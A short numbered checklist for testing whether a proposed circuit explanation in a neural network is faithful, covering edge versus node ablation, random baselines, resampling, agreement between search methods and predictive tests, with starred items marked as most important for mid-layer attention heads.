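An asterisk marks the checks that matter most for mid-layer heads, which act mainly through later heads.

1. Does the ablation match the claim? If the explanation names connections, ablate edges, and report the score with at least one other ablation.*
2. Does removing the circuit hurt more than removing a random set with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks?
3. Do the circuit and the full model respond in the same way when several heads are missing together?*
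4. How much does faithfulness vary between prompts?
5. Does the circuit survive at least 100 resamples of the prompts, and does it reproduce the behaviour well enough for its stability to matter?
6. Does removing the heads alone, without the MLP blocks, hurt this task more than unrelated ones?*
7. Does a second search method find the same parts? Where the methods disagree, use exact patches.
8. Does the explanation predict the result of a new experiment that a rival explanation would get wrong?
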